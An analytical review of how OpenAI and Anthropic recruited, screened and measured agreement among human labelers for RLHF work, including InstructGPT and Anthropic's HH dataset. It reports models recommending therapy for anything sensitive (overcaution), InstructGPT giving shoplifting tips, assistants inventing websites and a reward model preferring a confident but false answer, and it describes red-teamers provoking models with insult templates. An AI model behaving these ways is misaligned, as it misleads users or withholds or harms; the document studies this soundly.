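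For the final evaluation, two labelers read each of 40 popular books from 2020, which took more than 12 hours per book on average. Each wrote a summary and then rated the models' summaries. The two agreed nearly 80% of the time on which of the models' summaries were better. That is higher than any rate of agreement between labelers in the Reddit project, but these labelers knew the text far better, and the summaries came from models of different sizes and kinds, so some pairs were probably easy to judge. In the training data, even carefully selected labelers agreed less often when the lower-level summaries they worked from were less coherent.

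Wu and colleagues also dealt with the preference for long summaries by instructing labelers to treat a summary's length as its budget and judge how well the summary had used it. Length then had no significant effect on the ratings. So a clear instruction can correct at least some habits that might otherwise look like a fault in the labelers. The instruction may have worked so well because these labelers were experienced and in frequent contact with the researchers.

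In *WebGPT* (Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, 2021), labelers compared pairs of answers to questions instead of summaries. The model searched the web and wrote paragraph-length answers with references. Candidates went through a paid trial of a few hours, and the researchers checked their work by hand. The researchers also completed about 100 comparisons themselves, gave the same ones to every labeler, and monitored the agreement rates. They didn't describe a minimum agreement rate, so it is unclear whether anyone lost the work for low agreement.

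The final agreement rates were 74% between researchers and labelers and 73% between labelers. The 77% for Reddit summaries isn't directly comparable because it leaves out ties. Nakano and colleagues kept ties and counted half a match when one person called the answers equal and the other had a preference. If one comparison in ten was scored this way, leaving those out would raise the 74% to about 77%.

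Each comparison took about ten minutes. Labelers rated the sources, marked how well the references supported each claim, and then gave an overall verdict. The researchers asked them only whether a claim had a reliable reference or was common knowledge, because establishing whether it was true would have been difficult and subjective. They paid labelers by the hour and used a questionnaire to ask what shortcuts they had found. Asking that question in 2019 might have exposed the copying rule much earlier.

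WebGPT used 56 contractors, but the five most productive supplied about half the data. High agreement with researchers gives some assurance about those five contractors' work, but it doesn't show that they or the researchers judge answers as the public would.

The researchers similarly worried that their detailed criteria might not match what real users wanted. So when they compared the model's answers with the highest-voted answers on Reddit, they hired new contractors who had never seen the full instructions and gave them only a short set. They also removed the references from the model's answers, because Reddit answers seldom have any. The new contractors preferred the model's answers 69% of the time. Under the usual procedure, labelers preferred the model's answers to ones that people had written with the same browsing tool 56% of the time. Because the model's answers were compared with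 different answers in each case, we can't tell from the two figures whether the new contractors judged differently from the trained ones. But the 69% is evidence that people who had not learned the researchers' criteria liked the model's answers too. Nakano and colleagues considered the 56% more meaningful, partly because, with such short instructions, they couldn't tell what the new contractors had based their choices on.

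## March 2022: the InstructGPT screening test and its unscreened comparison group

By 2021, OpenAI's customers were asking its language models for much more than summaries. Ouyang and colleagues trained InstructGPT using prompts that customers had typed into the Playground, a web page for trying OpenAI's models. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts used for the training comparisons, and labelers wrote the rest. Almost half of the customers' prompts asked for new text, such as an advertisement or a short story. Another 12% were open questions, 11% asked for ideas, and only 4% asked for a summary.

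Labelers marked about 7% of the training prompts as sensitive and about 8% as asking for opinions. OpenAI's earlier screening for summary work couldn't show how a candidate would handle such prompts. Someone who reliably picks the more accurate summary might still miss an insult aimed at a group they know little about. The researchers therefore designed a new test to find labelers who were sensitive to the preferences of different demographic groups and good at spotting potentially harmful outputs.

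The test covered writing as well as judging because the new labelers also had to write answers. InstructGPT started as GPT-3, OpenAI's large general-purpose language model, and before any RLHF the researchers trained it to imitate labelers' answers to about 13,000 prompts.

### The four criteria

Candidates came from Upwork and Scale AI, and the researchers assessed them in four ways:

1. **Flagging sensitive text.** The researchers put together a set of prompts and outputs, some of which could arouse strong negative feelings because they were toxic, sexual, violent, judgmental or political, for example. They labeled the set themselves and measured how often each candidate agreed with them.
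2. **Ranking outputs.** Candidates ranked several outputs for the same customer prompt by overall quality, and the researchers compared the rankings with their own labels. This is the part closest to the screening of 2020.
3. **Answering sensitive prompts.** Candidates wrote their own answers to a few prompts that called for some nuance. The researchers rated each answer from 1 to 7 and averaged the ratings.
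4. **Knowledge of different groups.** The researchers asked candidates for which topics or cultural groups they felt comfortable identifying sensitive speech. They wanted a team that could recognize it across many areas between them, but for legal reasons they couldn't hire by demographic group.

The flagging, ranking and writing tasks tested how well candidates' judgment matched the researchers'. A candidate who thought a political joke was harmless lost a point if the researchers had flagged it. But on the question about cultural groups, the researchers had to take candidates at their word. The value of their answers to it also depended on who else was on the team, so a tenth person who knew American politics well would have added less than the first who knew Bangladeshi politics.

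### Why 75% was not a pass mark

Ouyang and colleagues used what they call soft cutoffs of 75% agreement for flagging and for comparisons, and 6 out of 7 for the written answers. Working from anonymized results, they picked people who did well on all four criteria, and they made the final choice subjectively because the fourth had no objective score. They could therefore have hired someone with 73% agreement and turned away someone who met every cutoff. They didn't publish the number of candidates or the scores of the people they hired, so nobody outside OpenAI can tell how often either happened.

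A strict 75% standard would have been demanding for rankings, since two researchers in the summarization project agreed with each other only 73 ± 4% of the time. Customer prompts are a different task, and the InstructGPT researchers didn't publish their own agreement rate, but if they agreed about as often, some of them could have failed the screening test.

Some candidates would also have passed or failed by luck. If the test had 100 separate comparisons, a candidate who agreed with the researchers 78% of the time in the long run would score below 75% about one time in five. The actual number of comparisons is unknown.

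The 75% cutoff for flagging is harder to interpret because its difficulty depends on the share of test items that were sensitive. A candidate who flagged nothing would score 80% and pass if 20 of 100 items were sensitive, but would score only 50% if 50 were. The researchers say only that some items were sensitive, so readers can't apply the usual correction for chance agreement.

The main text of the later version of *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, published at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes a test of sensitivity to different groups and to harmful outputs but leaves the details to an appendix. It also omits a sentence from the earlier version stating that agreement with researchers had guided the hiring, so readers could miss the agreement criteria.

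### What the labelers did once hired

The researchers trained the new labelers, gave them detailed instructions for each task and answered their questions in a shared chat room, much as OpenAI had done for summaries. To collect comparisons faster, they showed each labeler between four and nine outputs for the same prompt. The labeler rated each output from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about its content, then ranked all the outputs from best to worst.

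A ranking of K outputs contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four outputs give 6 comparisons and nine give 36. These comparisons are closely related, because an output ranked first of nine wins eight comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted, learning the training examples too closely and doing worse on new ones. They solved this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together. The website encouraged ties between outputs of similar quality, and the researchers left tied pairs out of the training.

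While labelers were producing training data, the researchers told them to put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness. For the final evaluations, the researchers instead told them that truthfulness and harmlessness mattered more on most tasks. A labeler could still prefer the more helpful output if it was much more helpful and only slightly less truthful or harmless, and the subject wasn't a high-stakes one such as medical or legal advice. In borderline cases, labelers were to ask themselves which output they would rather get from a customer assistant.

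Ouyang and colleagues said that truthfulness and harmlessness were what they really cared about, but they had put helpfulness first in training because they hadn't yet settled when a model should refuse a request. How much a model should refuse depends on the application, and a model that learns to refuse may also refuse innocent requests.

OpenAI chose labelers partly for their ability to recognize harmful text, then asked them to rank such text highly if it was what the user wanted. One of the paper's examples is a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 replied with a list of similar questions. InstructGPT gave several suggestions, and the researchers attributed this to training data that prioritized helpfulness.

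For a while labelers also marked outputs as "potentially harmful", but this required too much guesswork about how someone would use the text. The researchers replaced the question with narrower ones, such as whether an output contained violent content or denigrated a protected group. Most of these problems came up too rarely in customers' prompts to show a significant difference between models. The labelers' ability to recognize sensitive text was probably more useful in a separate test, where they rated the toxicity of the models' continuations of 1,729 prompts, many of them toxic. InstructGPT was less toxic than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for a respectful answer, and about the same when it didn't.

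### The labelers who took no test

To learn whether InstructGPT would also suit people who had not trained it, the researchers hired a second group of labelers from the same vendors. They gave this group no screening test and used none of its judgments for training. These held-out labelers are the closest thing to a control group in OpenAI's early work on screening.

The unscreened labelers agreed with one another more often than the screened ones did. The corrected figures below use the chance-corrected agreement formula with k = 2.

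| Group | Screening test | Labeler–labeler agreement | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training labelers | Yes | 72.6 ± 1.5% | 0.45 |
| Held-out labelers | No | 77.3 ± 1.3% | 0.55 |

The gap is 4.7 points. If the two margins are independent, the margin on the gap is √(1.5² + 1.3²), or about 2.0 points, so the gap is larger than its margin of error. The paper describes its error bars as 95% confidence intervals. Even if these margins were standard errors, which are about half as wide as 95% margins, a 95% interval for the gap would run from 0.8 to 8.6 points and still exclude zero.

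The stated error may be too small, however. If the researchers used the usual formula for independent comparisons, 77.3 ± 1.3% implies about 4,000 comparisons. Each ranking produced 6 to 36 comparisons, so the 4,000 could have come from as few as 110 prompts or as many as 670. Two labelers who differ over one output will disagree on several pairs at once, so the real uncertainty is greater than the formula gives. The margins would need to be about 2.4 times as wide to cover the gap. That is possible if most of the rankings were long, but the researchers didn't describe their calculation.

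Even if the gap is real, it is a fairly small difference in behavior. If everyone in a group picks the group's usual choice equally often on every pair, 72.6% agreement means that each person picks it about 84% of the time, and 77.3% agreement means about 87%.

Slightly easier comparisons could account for the held-out labelers' higher agreement, 77.3% against the training labelers' 72.6%. Ouyang and colleagues don't say which outputs each group was comparing when they measured agreement. Most of the training comparisons were between outputs of supervised models, which had learned from the labelers' written answers and produced text of similar quality. The evaluations also included GPT-3, which often failed to follow the instruction at all, so some of those choices were probably obvious. The held-out labelers did no training work, so if the 72.6% comes partly from training data and the 77.3%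 only from evaluations, they had easier comparisons. In the summarization project, the choice of model alone had made a bigger difference to labelers' agreement than this.

The two groups may also have worked under different instructions. The held-out labelers presumably followed the evaluation rules, while some of the screened labelers' judgments may date from earlier instructions that the researchers later amended because they were confusing or inconsistent. The researchers also don't say how they counted ties, which could affect the comparison.

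The test itself may also have lowered agreement. The researchers had looked for people who together knew about many cultural groups, and such people may disagree about sensitive text. But this can't explain the whole gap. If 7% of the comparisons were on sensitive prompts and the screened labelers agreed on those only half the time, as they would by guessing, their overall agreement rate would fall by about two percentage points.

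Even a real gap on identical comparisons would not show that the screening had failed, because the test selected for agreement with researchers and the 77.3% measures agreement among labelers. The held-out labelers might have shared a standard of their own, as the labelers of Reddit summaries seem to have done in 2019. They might equally have agreed with the researchers more often than the screened team did, which would make the test useless or worse. Deciding between these explanations would require knowing how often each group agreed with the researchers on the same comparisons.

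Ouyang and colleagues used agreement with researchers to choose labelers, but they don't report how often either the screened or the unscreened group agreed with researchers. They also don't report how often researchers agreed with each other on customer prompts. They compare the 72.6% agreement among their screened labelers only with the 73% agreement among researchers comparing summaries. OpenAI's summarization and WebGPT projects had both reported how often labelers agreed with researchers, so InstructGPT is a step back in this respect.

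The comparison also doesn't isolate labelers who would have failed the test. The held-out group skipped it, so the group probably included some people who would have passed easily. The more of them there were, the less the two groups differed. The researchers don't report how many people were in the held-out group or whether they had the same training and chat room access as the screened labelers.

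### Whether the model suited other people

The held-out labelers also preferred InstructGPT to GPT-3, at about the same rate as the labelers who had trained it. Labelers compared each model's outputs with those of a supervised model with 175 billion parameters, which ranked near the middle of the models tested. By this measure, held-out labelers rated every size of InstructGPT well above GPT-3, both on prompts that customers had written for InstructGPT and on prompts written for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that InstructGPT had not simply overfitted to the preferences of its training labelers.

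This is good evidence that the improvement over GPT-3 didn't depend on the particular tastes of 40 people. But GPT-3 was easy to beat. When a prompt in French asked for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, GPT-3 responded with three more writing assignments, none of them about a frog, while InstructGPT wrote the story. People with very different ideas of a good story would choose InstructGPT here, so the result can't show whether the two groups would also agree when choosing between two competent answers. The training labelers' preference was similarly lopsided in the main result, where they chose the largest InstructGPT over the largest GPT-3 85 ± 3% of the time. That fell to 71 ± 4% when the researchers gave GPT-3 some examples of the task to help it follow instructions.

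The researchers also split the training labelers into five groups and trained reward models on four groups at a time. These models predicted 69.6 ± 0.9% of the held-out group's choices, compared with 72.4 ± 0.4% for the groups they were trained on. All five groups had passed the screening, so the small drop measures only how well a reward model generalizes from some screened labelers to others.

Neither experiment tested how screening affected the finished model. That would have required training a second InstructGPT on unscreened labelers' judgments, then having both groups of labelers and the researchers compare the two models' outputs. The held-out labelers could have supplied the training data, but the researchers used them only to judge outputs.

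### The price of a small team

Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 people and kept the team small because it is easier to stay in close contact with a few people who do the work full-time. Most of the labelers were English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia. Of the 19 who answered a voluntary survey, about three-quarters were under 35 and nearly 90% had a university degree. The researchers acknowledged that the group was clearly not representative of everyone who would use the models or be affected by them. Later studies have looked at whose views this kind of selection leaves out.

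The labelers seem to have been content with the arrangement. Everyone who answered the survey agreed that the instructions were clear, and about 90% said the pay was fair. In the conference version's checklist, the researchers confirm that they did not report hourly wages or total payments, which makes it hard to compare conditions with those in 2019, when the pay gave freelancers a reason to hurry.

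In a section headed "Who are we aligning to?", the researchers listed the people whose preferences had shaped the model. First were the labelers, who wrote the demonstrations, made the comparisons, and disagreed with each other on about 27% of their choices. The researchers then listed themselves, and by extension OpenAI, because they had written the instructions and settled difficult cases in the chat room.

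The researchers could have added the screening test. Instructions affect how labelers judge, but labelers can still misread them or disagree without saying so. Selection by agreement works earlier, by favoring people who already tend to choose as the researchers do. The two effects reinforce each other, and the published figures can't be used to separate them.

Customers also had an influence, because their prompts determined what the model was trained on. They may not want what their own users want. The researchers gave the example of a company that wants people to spend as much time as possible on its platform. OpenAI's customers also weren't typical of the people who might use a language model. For most of the project, OpenAI admitted them from a waitlist, and the first names on it came from its own employees. Labelers had to infer what these customers wanted from the prompt alone, and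 they skipped prompts where the task was very unclear.

Ouyang and colleagues did not claim that any of these groups was the right source of preferences. They said they had shown that the method could align a model to one particular group for one application. They thought it impossible to train a single model that would suit everyone, and suggested building models that could adapt to the values of different groups. They acknowledged that someone would still have to decide which groups to include.

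The InstructGPT researchers doubted that the average preference was always the right target when labelers disagreed. They suggested that for text that mainly affects a minority group, the preferences of labelers from that group might deserve more weight. They had asked candidates which cultural groups they knew well, but only one labeler judged most comparisons. The researchers therefore usually had no second opinion to weigh against the first, and could not have learned from their own data where such groups differ.

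## April 2022: Anthropic leaves the judgment to crowdworkers

A month after OpenAI's InstructGPT paper, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic described how they had trained a chat assistant on people's choices. Crowdworkers held conversations with a model. At each turn the model gave two replies, the crowdworker picked one, and the conversation continued from there. In one version of the task, crowdworkers asked for help, such as with editing a document or thinking through a plan, and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the other, called red-teaming, they tried to provoke the model into behaving badly and picked the more harmful reply. Crowdworkers did not have to pass a test of agreement with the researchers to do either task.

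### Anthropic's first crowdworkers

Anthropic had used a similar chat task the year before. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that an AI assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless (HHH). They called all three criteria at least somewhat subjective and noted that people and cultures differ over what counts as harmful. They thought whoever deploys a model must take responsibility for how these terms are defined.

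In that paper, crowdworkers made about 6,000 comparisons to show which models people preferred, among models of about 200 million to 52 billion parameters. The researchers shuffled the positions of the two replies and slowed the faster model to match the slower one, so that crowdworkers couldn't easily tell which model wrote which reply. Ratings rose steadily with size up to 13 billion parameters, then hardly changed between 13 and 52 billion.

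Askell and colleagues didn't believe that the two largest models were equally capable. They blamed the crowdworkers' training and incentives. These were MTurk workers in the US with the "master" qualification, which Amazon gives to people with a good record. They had only simple instructions and an implicit reason to finish quickly. OpenAI had made much the same complaint about its labelers in 2019. The two models' replies may also have been about equally useful for the things crowdworkers asked. The researchers didn't report their own choices on the same pairs, so this can't be ruled out.

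### Why the researchers didn't define "helpful"

Bai and colleagues expected human feedback to have the biggest advantage over other methods where people have complex intuitions that are easy to elicit but hard to turn into rules. For example, most people can tell which of two replies about a quarrel with a neighbor is more useful, but few could write a rule that would always match their choice. On this view, giving people a long definition of "helpful" would defeat part of the purpose of asking them. The researchers chose conversation as the task because it is familiar and almost any text-based job can be done through it.

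Bai and colleagues also wanted to find out whether the training method worked, and almost any sensible idea of helpfulness would do for that. They acknowledged that they had avoided the question of how a deployed model should behave, and said that researchers alone shouldn't answer it. They suggested that an independent organization with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could produce preference data, with more of society involved in its decisions. So they weren't claiming that MTurk workers were the right people to set standards for an AI assistant.

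Their other reason was cost. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would repay the money about as well as a smaller dataset with heavier checks. Their own results give a rough idea of what was at stake. For helpfulness, they found that a reward model with P parameters, trained on D comparisons, predicted crowdworkers' choices with an accuracy of roughly

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007 log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015 log(D / 80,000)

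If these are natural logarithms, halving the number of comparisons lowers accuracy by about one percentage point. Buying three labels for each comparison on the same budget would cut the number of comparisons to a third and lower accuracy by about 1.6 points. Better labels would therefore have needed to raise accuracy by only a point or two to make up for the smaller dataset.

Cleaner labels might have added little, since scattered errors usually do a reward model little harm. Accuracy here also measures how well the model predicts the same crowdworkers' choices, so a checked dataset could have been closer to what users want without raising accuracy. Anthropic didn't collect one for comparison, so the hope remained plausible but untested.

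### Choosing people who wrote well

The researchers began by inviting master-qualified MTurk workers in the US to chat with the models. They had also tried MTurk's general and international workers, but spot checks suggested that the data was considerably worse. They didn't study this systematically.

Anthropic's researchers evaluated only the roughly 20 crowdworkers who had produced about 80% of the data so far. They judged these workers mainly on how sophisticated and varied their conversations were, and drew up a list of "select" workers to keep for the rest of the project. They banned a few people whose data was very poor. They also hired freelancers on Upwork after similarly light checks. Eventually about 30 select workers, half from MTurk and half from Upwork, received the high-priority tasks. A larger group of MTurk workers did mostly red-teaming, on a less regular schedule.

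This method rested on the conjecture that people who write well and have interesting conversations are better judges of a model's replies. Writing was also easier to check than labels, because a researcher could skim a few conversations and form an impression.

The researchers never tested the conjecture directly, but one of their trials counts against it. They asked crowdworkers to review each other's conversations, rating the choice at each turn and the overall quality. They considered using people's performance as reviewers to estimate how well they held conversations, but the two measures agreed poorly. If good writers were also good judges, the measures should have agreed well. But the review scores were noisy, and the researchers don't explain how they calculated them, so a modest connection could have gone unnoticed.

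The researchers' strongest argument against screening by agreement came from the same trial, which found that how often a reviewer agreed with the original crowdworker was a poor indicator of the conversation's quality. As conversations became more sophisticated, choosing between the replies became harder, so people who often discussed difficult topics tended to get lower agreement scores. A strict cutoff would have removed some of the people the researchers most wanted to keep. The researchers also updated the models frequently, which made scores hard to compare from month to month.

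Each of Anthropic's crowdworkers created a new conversation, so no two people faced the same choices, whereas every candidate for OpenAI's summarization project could judge the same summaries. Bai and colleagues thought this made the usual checks against researchers' labels hard to adapt. But they could have saved a hundred conversations, labeled the replies themselves and used the set to screen every candidate. They did later label about 320 saved comparisons to measure agreement.

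Their method also favored fast workers. A thoughtful worker who completed only a few conversations would never have been among the 20 whose work the researchers examined. MTurk workers earned a fixed amount per task, while Upwork freelancers could earn an hourly wage, which the researchers found better for encouraging very high-quality conversations. Each platform supplied about half of the select group, but MTurk workers usually produced 80–85% of its comparisons each week. They took on more tasks, and their pay rewarded quick conversations. The researchers tried to keep everyone's pay well above California's minimum wage and raised it when slow models held people up. But most of the data still came from people with an incentive to work quickly, which Askell and colleagues had blamed for poor judgments a few months earlier.

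### A crowd of about thirty

In Anthropic's main dataset, usually only one crowdworker judged each pair of responses. The worker's choice determined how the conversation continued, so only the person holding the conversation could make that choice. Bai and colleagues don't state how many labels each comparison received, but this procedure produces one.

Any averaging happened later, when the reward model learned from many similar comparisons. The number of crowdworkers hardly matters for random errors, because 100,000 comparisons leave about as much random error whether they come from 20 people or 20,000. The number matters a great deal for lasting differences in taste, which more comparisons from the same people don't remove.

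The effective size of the crowd is 1 divided by the sum of each person's squared share of the data. If 20 people each supplied 4% and a very large number of others supplied the rest, that is

1 / (20 × 0.04²) ≈ 31

The mixture of tastes would then be about as reliable as a poll of 31 people. If half of all suitable crowdworkers preferred short answers, the share in a group that size could easily fall between a third and two-thirds. The effective number was probably lower than 31, because the top 20 crowdworkers are unlikely to have contributed equally. OpenAI had about 40 labelers for InstructGPT, so Anthropic's crowdworkers probably gave it no wider a sample of tastes.

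The select workers also had much in common. Of the 28 who answered an anonymous survey, 19 were white, 20 had a college degree, and nobody was 55 or older. The dataset's diversity is easier to defend in terms of its conversations, because crowdworkers picked their own topics and the researchers generally discouraged repetition.

Anthropic collected the comparisons in three tranches, with better models writing the replies each time. The last column shows how often the final reward model predicted crowdworkers' choices on comparisons it hadn't trained on.

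| Tranche | Source of most replies | Helpfulness | Red-teaming | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | A model trained to imitate a polite, helpful assistant | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | The best of several replies, usually 16, according to an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Online | Models trained with RLHF and updated about once a week for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 | 67% |

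The data included about 162,000 comparisons from roughly 40,000 conversations. The researchers attributed the falling accuracy to the difficulty of telling good replies apart. The workforce also changed during the project, but the researchers thought its quality had probably improved, so careless labeling is a less likely explanation.

### How much guidance crowdworkers had

Bai and colleagues said they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmful" "as they see fit", but they also gave them quite a lot of guidance. Crowdworkers saw short instructions when they opened the task, and for helpfulness these linked to a longer page with worked examples. The page told them to ask whether a reply was a thoughtful, honest and reasonable attempt to help. They were to prefer direct answers to chatter, check specific factual claims, and take care never to reward a falsehood. They were also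 to be very suspicious of web links, because the assistant had no internet access and often invented websites. The assistant was supposed to politely refuse requests for help with anything highly inappropriate.

In one worked example, a user asks the price of a flight from Dallas to Atlanta. A reply that quotes $317 is "terrible", because the assistant couldn't know the price. A good reply admits that the assistant doesn't know, and the best reply also suggests a search engine and adds that such tickets probably cost a few hundred dollars. Another user asks how to introduce a new dog to the family cat. One reply gives sensible advice but credits it to the assistant's son Cody, an expert on animals. The instructions call this dishonest, because an AI has no son.

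These examples partly served the same purpose as OpenAI's paid training, but Anthropic didn't then test whether crowdworkers had adopted the researchers' standards or drop those who hadn't.

The researchers also discussed difficult cases with the select workers daily on Slack. Partway through the project, they sent out ideas for more advanced conversations. They suggested asking the model why it is important to include machine screws when cooking pasta, so that it would learn to contradict nonsensical questions. They also suggested asking for vital information and treating factual mistakes in the answer as harmful, which is a broader meaning of "harmful" than many people would use without guidance.

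The interface let crowdworkers say how strongly they preferred a reply. The instructions asked them to choose a button near the middle if both replies were equally good or bad, and the researchers discarded comparisons with the weakest preference. They gave the rest equal weight, however strong the preference. During the online tranche, Upwork freelancers could also rewrite a reply. The researchers then recorded the rewritten version as better than the original without asking anyone to compare them. This affected less than 10% of that tranche.

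OpenAI's labelers had to weigh helpfulness against harm in a single ranking. Anthropic collected helpfulness and red-teaming comparisons in separate tasks, so its crowdworkers mostly judged one quality at a time, and the researchers set the balance when they combined the two datasets. That balance mattered because a reward model trained on only one of the datasets did much worse than chance on comparisons from the other.

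At an earlier stage, many of the trained models gave the same exaggerated response to anything remotely sensitive, recommending therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. Bai and colleagues traced this partly to their own procedure, in which red-teamers always picked the more harmful reply. As a result, the conversations got steadily worse, and the data contained few examples of a good answer to a harmful request. The researchers had tried asking for the less harmful reply, but some crowdworkers found that confusing while they were also trying to provoke harm, and made mistakes. Training on a larger share of helpfulness prompts partly solved the problem. Crowdworkers hadn't chosen this behavior, and selecting them differently wouldn't have prevented it.

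### What the 63% agreement rate means

After collecting the data, the researchers labeled about 320 comparisons from the first two tranches and agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, or 0.26 after correcting for chance. The researchers called this rate poor compared with OpenAI's recent work. If the comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about five points, which still leaves the rate well above the 50% expected from guessing.

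Bai and colleagues suspected that the sample was unrepresentative because their reward model's accuracy in predicting crowdworkers' choices was several percentage points lower on these comparisons than on the full test set. The pairs may have been unusually hard or the labels unusually noisy, so agreement across the whole dataset was probably somewhat higher than 63%.

Crowdworkers also knew better than the researchers what they wanted from a conversation. Someone who asks for advice about a job interview may prefer the reply that addresses their particular worry, which a researcher reading the conversation later has to guess. OpenAI's labelers and researchers, by contrast, were both reading someone else's Reddit post. Some of the disagreement between Anthropic's researchers and crowdworkers may therefore reflect this difference in knowledge.

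The biggest gap in the evidence is that Bai and colleagues don't discuss how often researchers agreed with one another. As with the 2019 figures, we can treat the agreement rate, once corrected for chance, as the product of the two groups' reliability. The published rate of 63% could then mean that researchers never erred and crowdworkers picked the better reply 63% of the time. It could also mean that both groups were equally reliable and each picked the better reply about 75% of the time (a corrected rate of √0.26 ≈ 0.51), in which case two researchers would also have agreed on only 63% of the comparisons. Outside researchers have since examined the released labels.

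The largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the crowdworkers did, even though Anthropic had trained it to predict the crowdworkers' choices. We would expect this if some of the crowdworkers' disagreement with the researchers was random error that the model had averaged out. A model that had perfectly learned a lasting difference in taste would have reproduced it. But the gap in agreement was small, as was the sample, so it could be chance. Some of the model's agreement with the researchers may also have come from its earlier training on Reddit and Stack Exchange votes and Wikipedia edits.

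### What the reward model learned

Bai and colleagues used the HHH evaluation to check the reward model against something other than crowdworkers' choices. Askell and colleagues had written its roughly 200 comparisons, each between a better and a worse reply. About 50 comparisons cover each of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, and another 50 cover other qualities. The reward model picked the better reply 86% of the time. Google's PaLM project had recently reported that people averaged 75%.

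Bai and colleagues took this as confirmation that the crowdworkers' data had taught the model the right lessons. The result is good evidence that unscreened crowdworkers can produce useful data. But Anthropic researchers had decided which replies were better, so the 86% is another measure of agreement with researchers, on examples they had written to make a point. Scoring above the human average means the model agreed with those researchers more often than other people did on average. The earlier training on Reddit, Stack Exchange and Wikipedia could also have raised the score.

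The researchers also tested whether the gaps between the reward model's scores predicted how often crowdworkers would choose the higher-scoring reply. When trained on helpfulness comparisons alone, the model was very well calibrated, meaning that its predicted rates closely matched the actual ones. When trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, it was slightly underconfident. Good calibration shows that the model accurately predicted crowdworkers' choices, including how often they disagreed, but not that those choices were right, since a model can also learn to predict poor judgments accurately.

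The reward model's worst errors on the HHH evaluation were about honesty. On three items, it confidently preferred a misleading reply that sounded thorough to a better one that admitted ignorance. In the most extreme case, a user asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant apologizes for not knowing and suggests Google. In the other, it claims to have searched a government website and explains the Electoral College in several fluent paragraphs, but it puts the number of electors at 270 and the number needed to win at 250, when the real figures are 538 and 270. The reward model strongly preferred the second reply. Researchers wrote both replies, while the reward model was trained only on replies written by models, so the unfamiliar style may also have contributed to the error.

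Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers often preferred replies containing web links that didn't work, which the researchers thought were probably among the easiest lies to expose. The longer instructions specifically warned about invented links, so the lack of a definition can't explain this preference. More likely, some crowdworkers hadn't read that page or didn't want to spend unpaid time opening links. The researchers hadn't expected them to do much fact-checking, even though the instructions asked for it. OpenAI's WebGPT labelers did check claims against sources, but that took much more labor per label.

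Screening might have helped a little here if the test had included dead links and the researchers had checked them. It would do less about mistakes that nobody notices. In one example from Bai and colleagues, a user asks where the word "gaol" comes from, and the assistant's reply contains subtle mistakes that the researchers thought most readers would need a reference work to detect. People don't penalize errors that subtle, so training doesn't teach the model to avoid them. The researchers concluded that other methods would probably be better for teaching honesty.

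### Whether people agreed about harm

*Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), a second Anthropic paper, gives more detail on the red-teaming half of the project. The researchers analyzed 38,961 attempts to provoke several kinds of model. The comparisons used to train the reward model came from the 17,739 attempts against one of these models, which had 52 billion parameters and a prompt telling it how to behave. The researchers left "harmful" undefined because they considered harm complex and subjective.

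The 324 red-teamers were all in the US, and 307 of them came from MTurk. About 50 people made roughly 80% of the attempts, though the work was less concentrated than for the helpfulness data. MTurk workers earned between $7.50 and $9.50 for five conversations, and some found ways to speed up. One template asked for an insulting term that starts with a certain letter and refers to a certain group. By changing the letter and the group, a crowdworker could produce many attempts with hardly any thought, but the resulting comparisons added little diversity.

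To find out whether people agreed about harm, Ganguli and colleagues took 1,000 of the conversations and had three other people review each one. Like the red-teamers, the reviewers rated how successfully the red-teamer had made the assistant say something bad, on a scale from 0 to 4. The researchers measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement like the measure used above, but estimates it from how often people gave each rating.

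| Raters | Scale | Fleiss's kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | 0 to 4 | 0.32 |
| Red-teamer and three reviewers | Success (3 or 4) or not | 0.49 |
| Three reviewers only | Success or not | 0.55 |

The researchers described this as poor to fair agreement, though it looks better as a percentage. If people counted about a third of attempts as successful, close to the red-teamers' own average of 35%, a kappa of 0.49 would mean two people agreed about 77% of the time. Agreement also rose when the researchers reduced the scale to two categories, so part of the disagreement was over how bad a reply was rather than whether it was bad.

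These figures aren't comparable with the 63%, because the reviewers judged whole conversations rather than choosing between two replies. But they support one explanation for the 63%, because the reviewers agreed with each other more than with the person who had held the conversation. Red-teamers knew what they had been trying to achieve and may have wanted to report success, whereas the reviewers had only the text. The reviewers were also all Upwork freelancers who could discuss examples with one another and with the researchers on Slack, which may have brought their standards closer.

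Agreement would have meant little for some conversations anyway. Red-teamers asked how to build bombs and make methamphetamine, and telling a dangerous answer from nonsense takes some knowledge of weapons or chemistry. Ganguli and colleagues didn't know which crowdworkers had that knowledge. They suggested bringing in specialist organizations, or letting crowdworkers mark the attacks that only an expert could judge.

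## What each choice bought, on the figures of 2022

By April 2022, both labs had published enough about their labelers for a rough comparison. The table below combines figures from Ziegler and colleagues, Stiennon and colleagues, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* and Bai and colleagues. The 2019 column covers only the summaries of Reddit posts, for which Ziegler and colleagues report an agreement rate of 38% in their appendix and 46% in their main text. The last column covers Anthropic's helpful-and-harmless (HH) comparison dataset. The corrected figures use the chance-corrected agreement formula, with k = 4 for 2019 and k = 2 for the rest.

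| | OpenAI, 2019 | OpenAI, 2020 | InstructGPT, 2022 | HH dataset, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How labelers kept or got the work | Hidden test questions | Speed and agreement with researchers | Four criteria, two of them agreement with researchers | High output, then spot checks of their writing |
| People | A large pool of freelancers | At least 36 | About 40 | About 30 select workers and a larger group |
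| Training labels | 60,000 choices among four summaries | 64,832 pairs | 33,207 rankings of 4–9 outputs | About 162,000 pairs |
| Who agreed | A researcher and a labeler | A researcher and a labeler | Two labelers | A researcher and a crowdworker |
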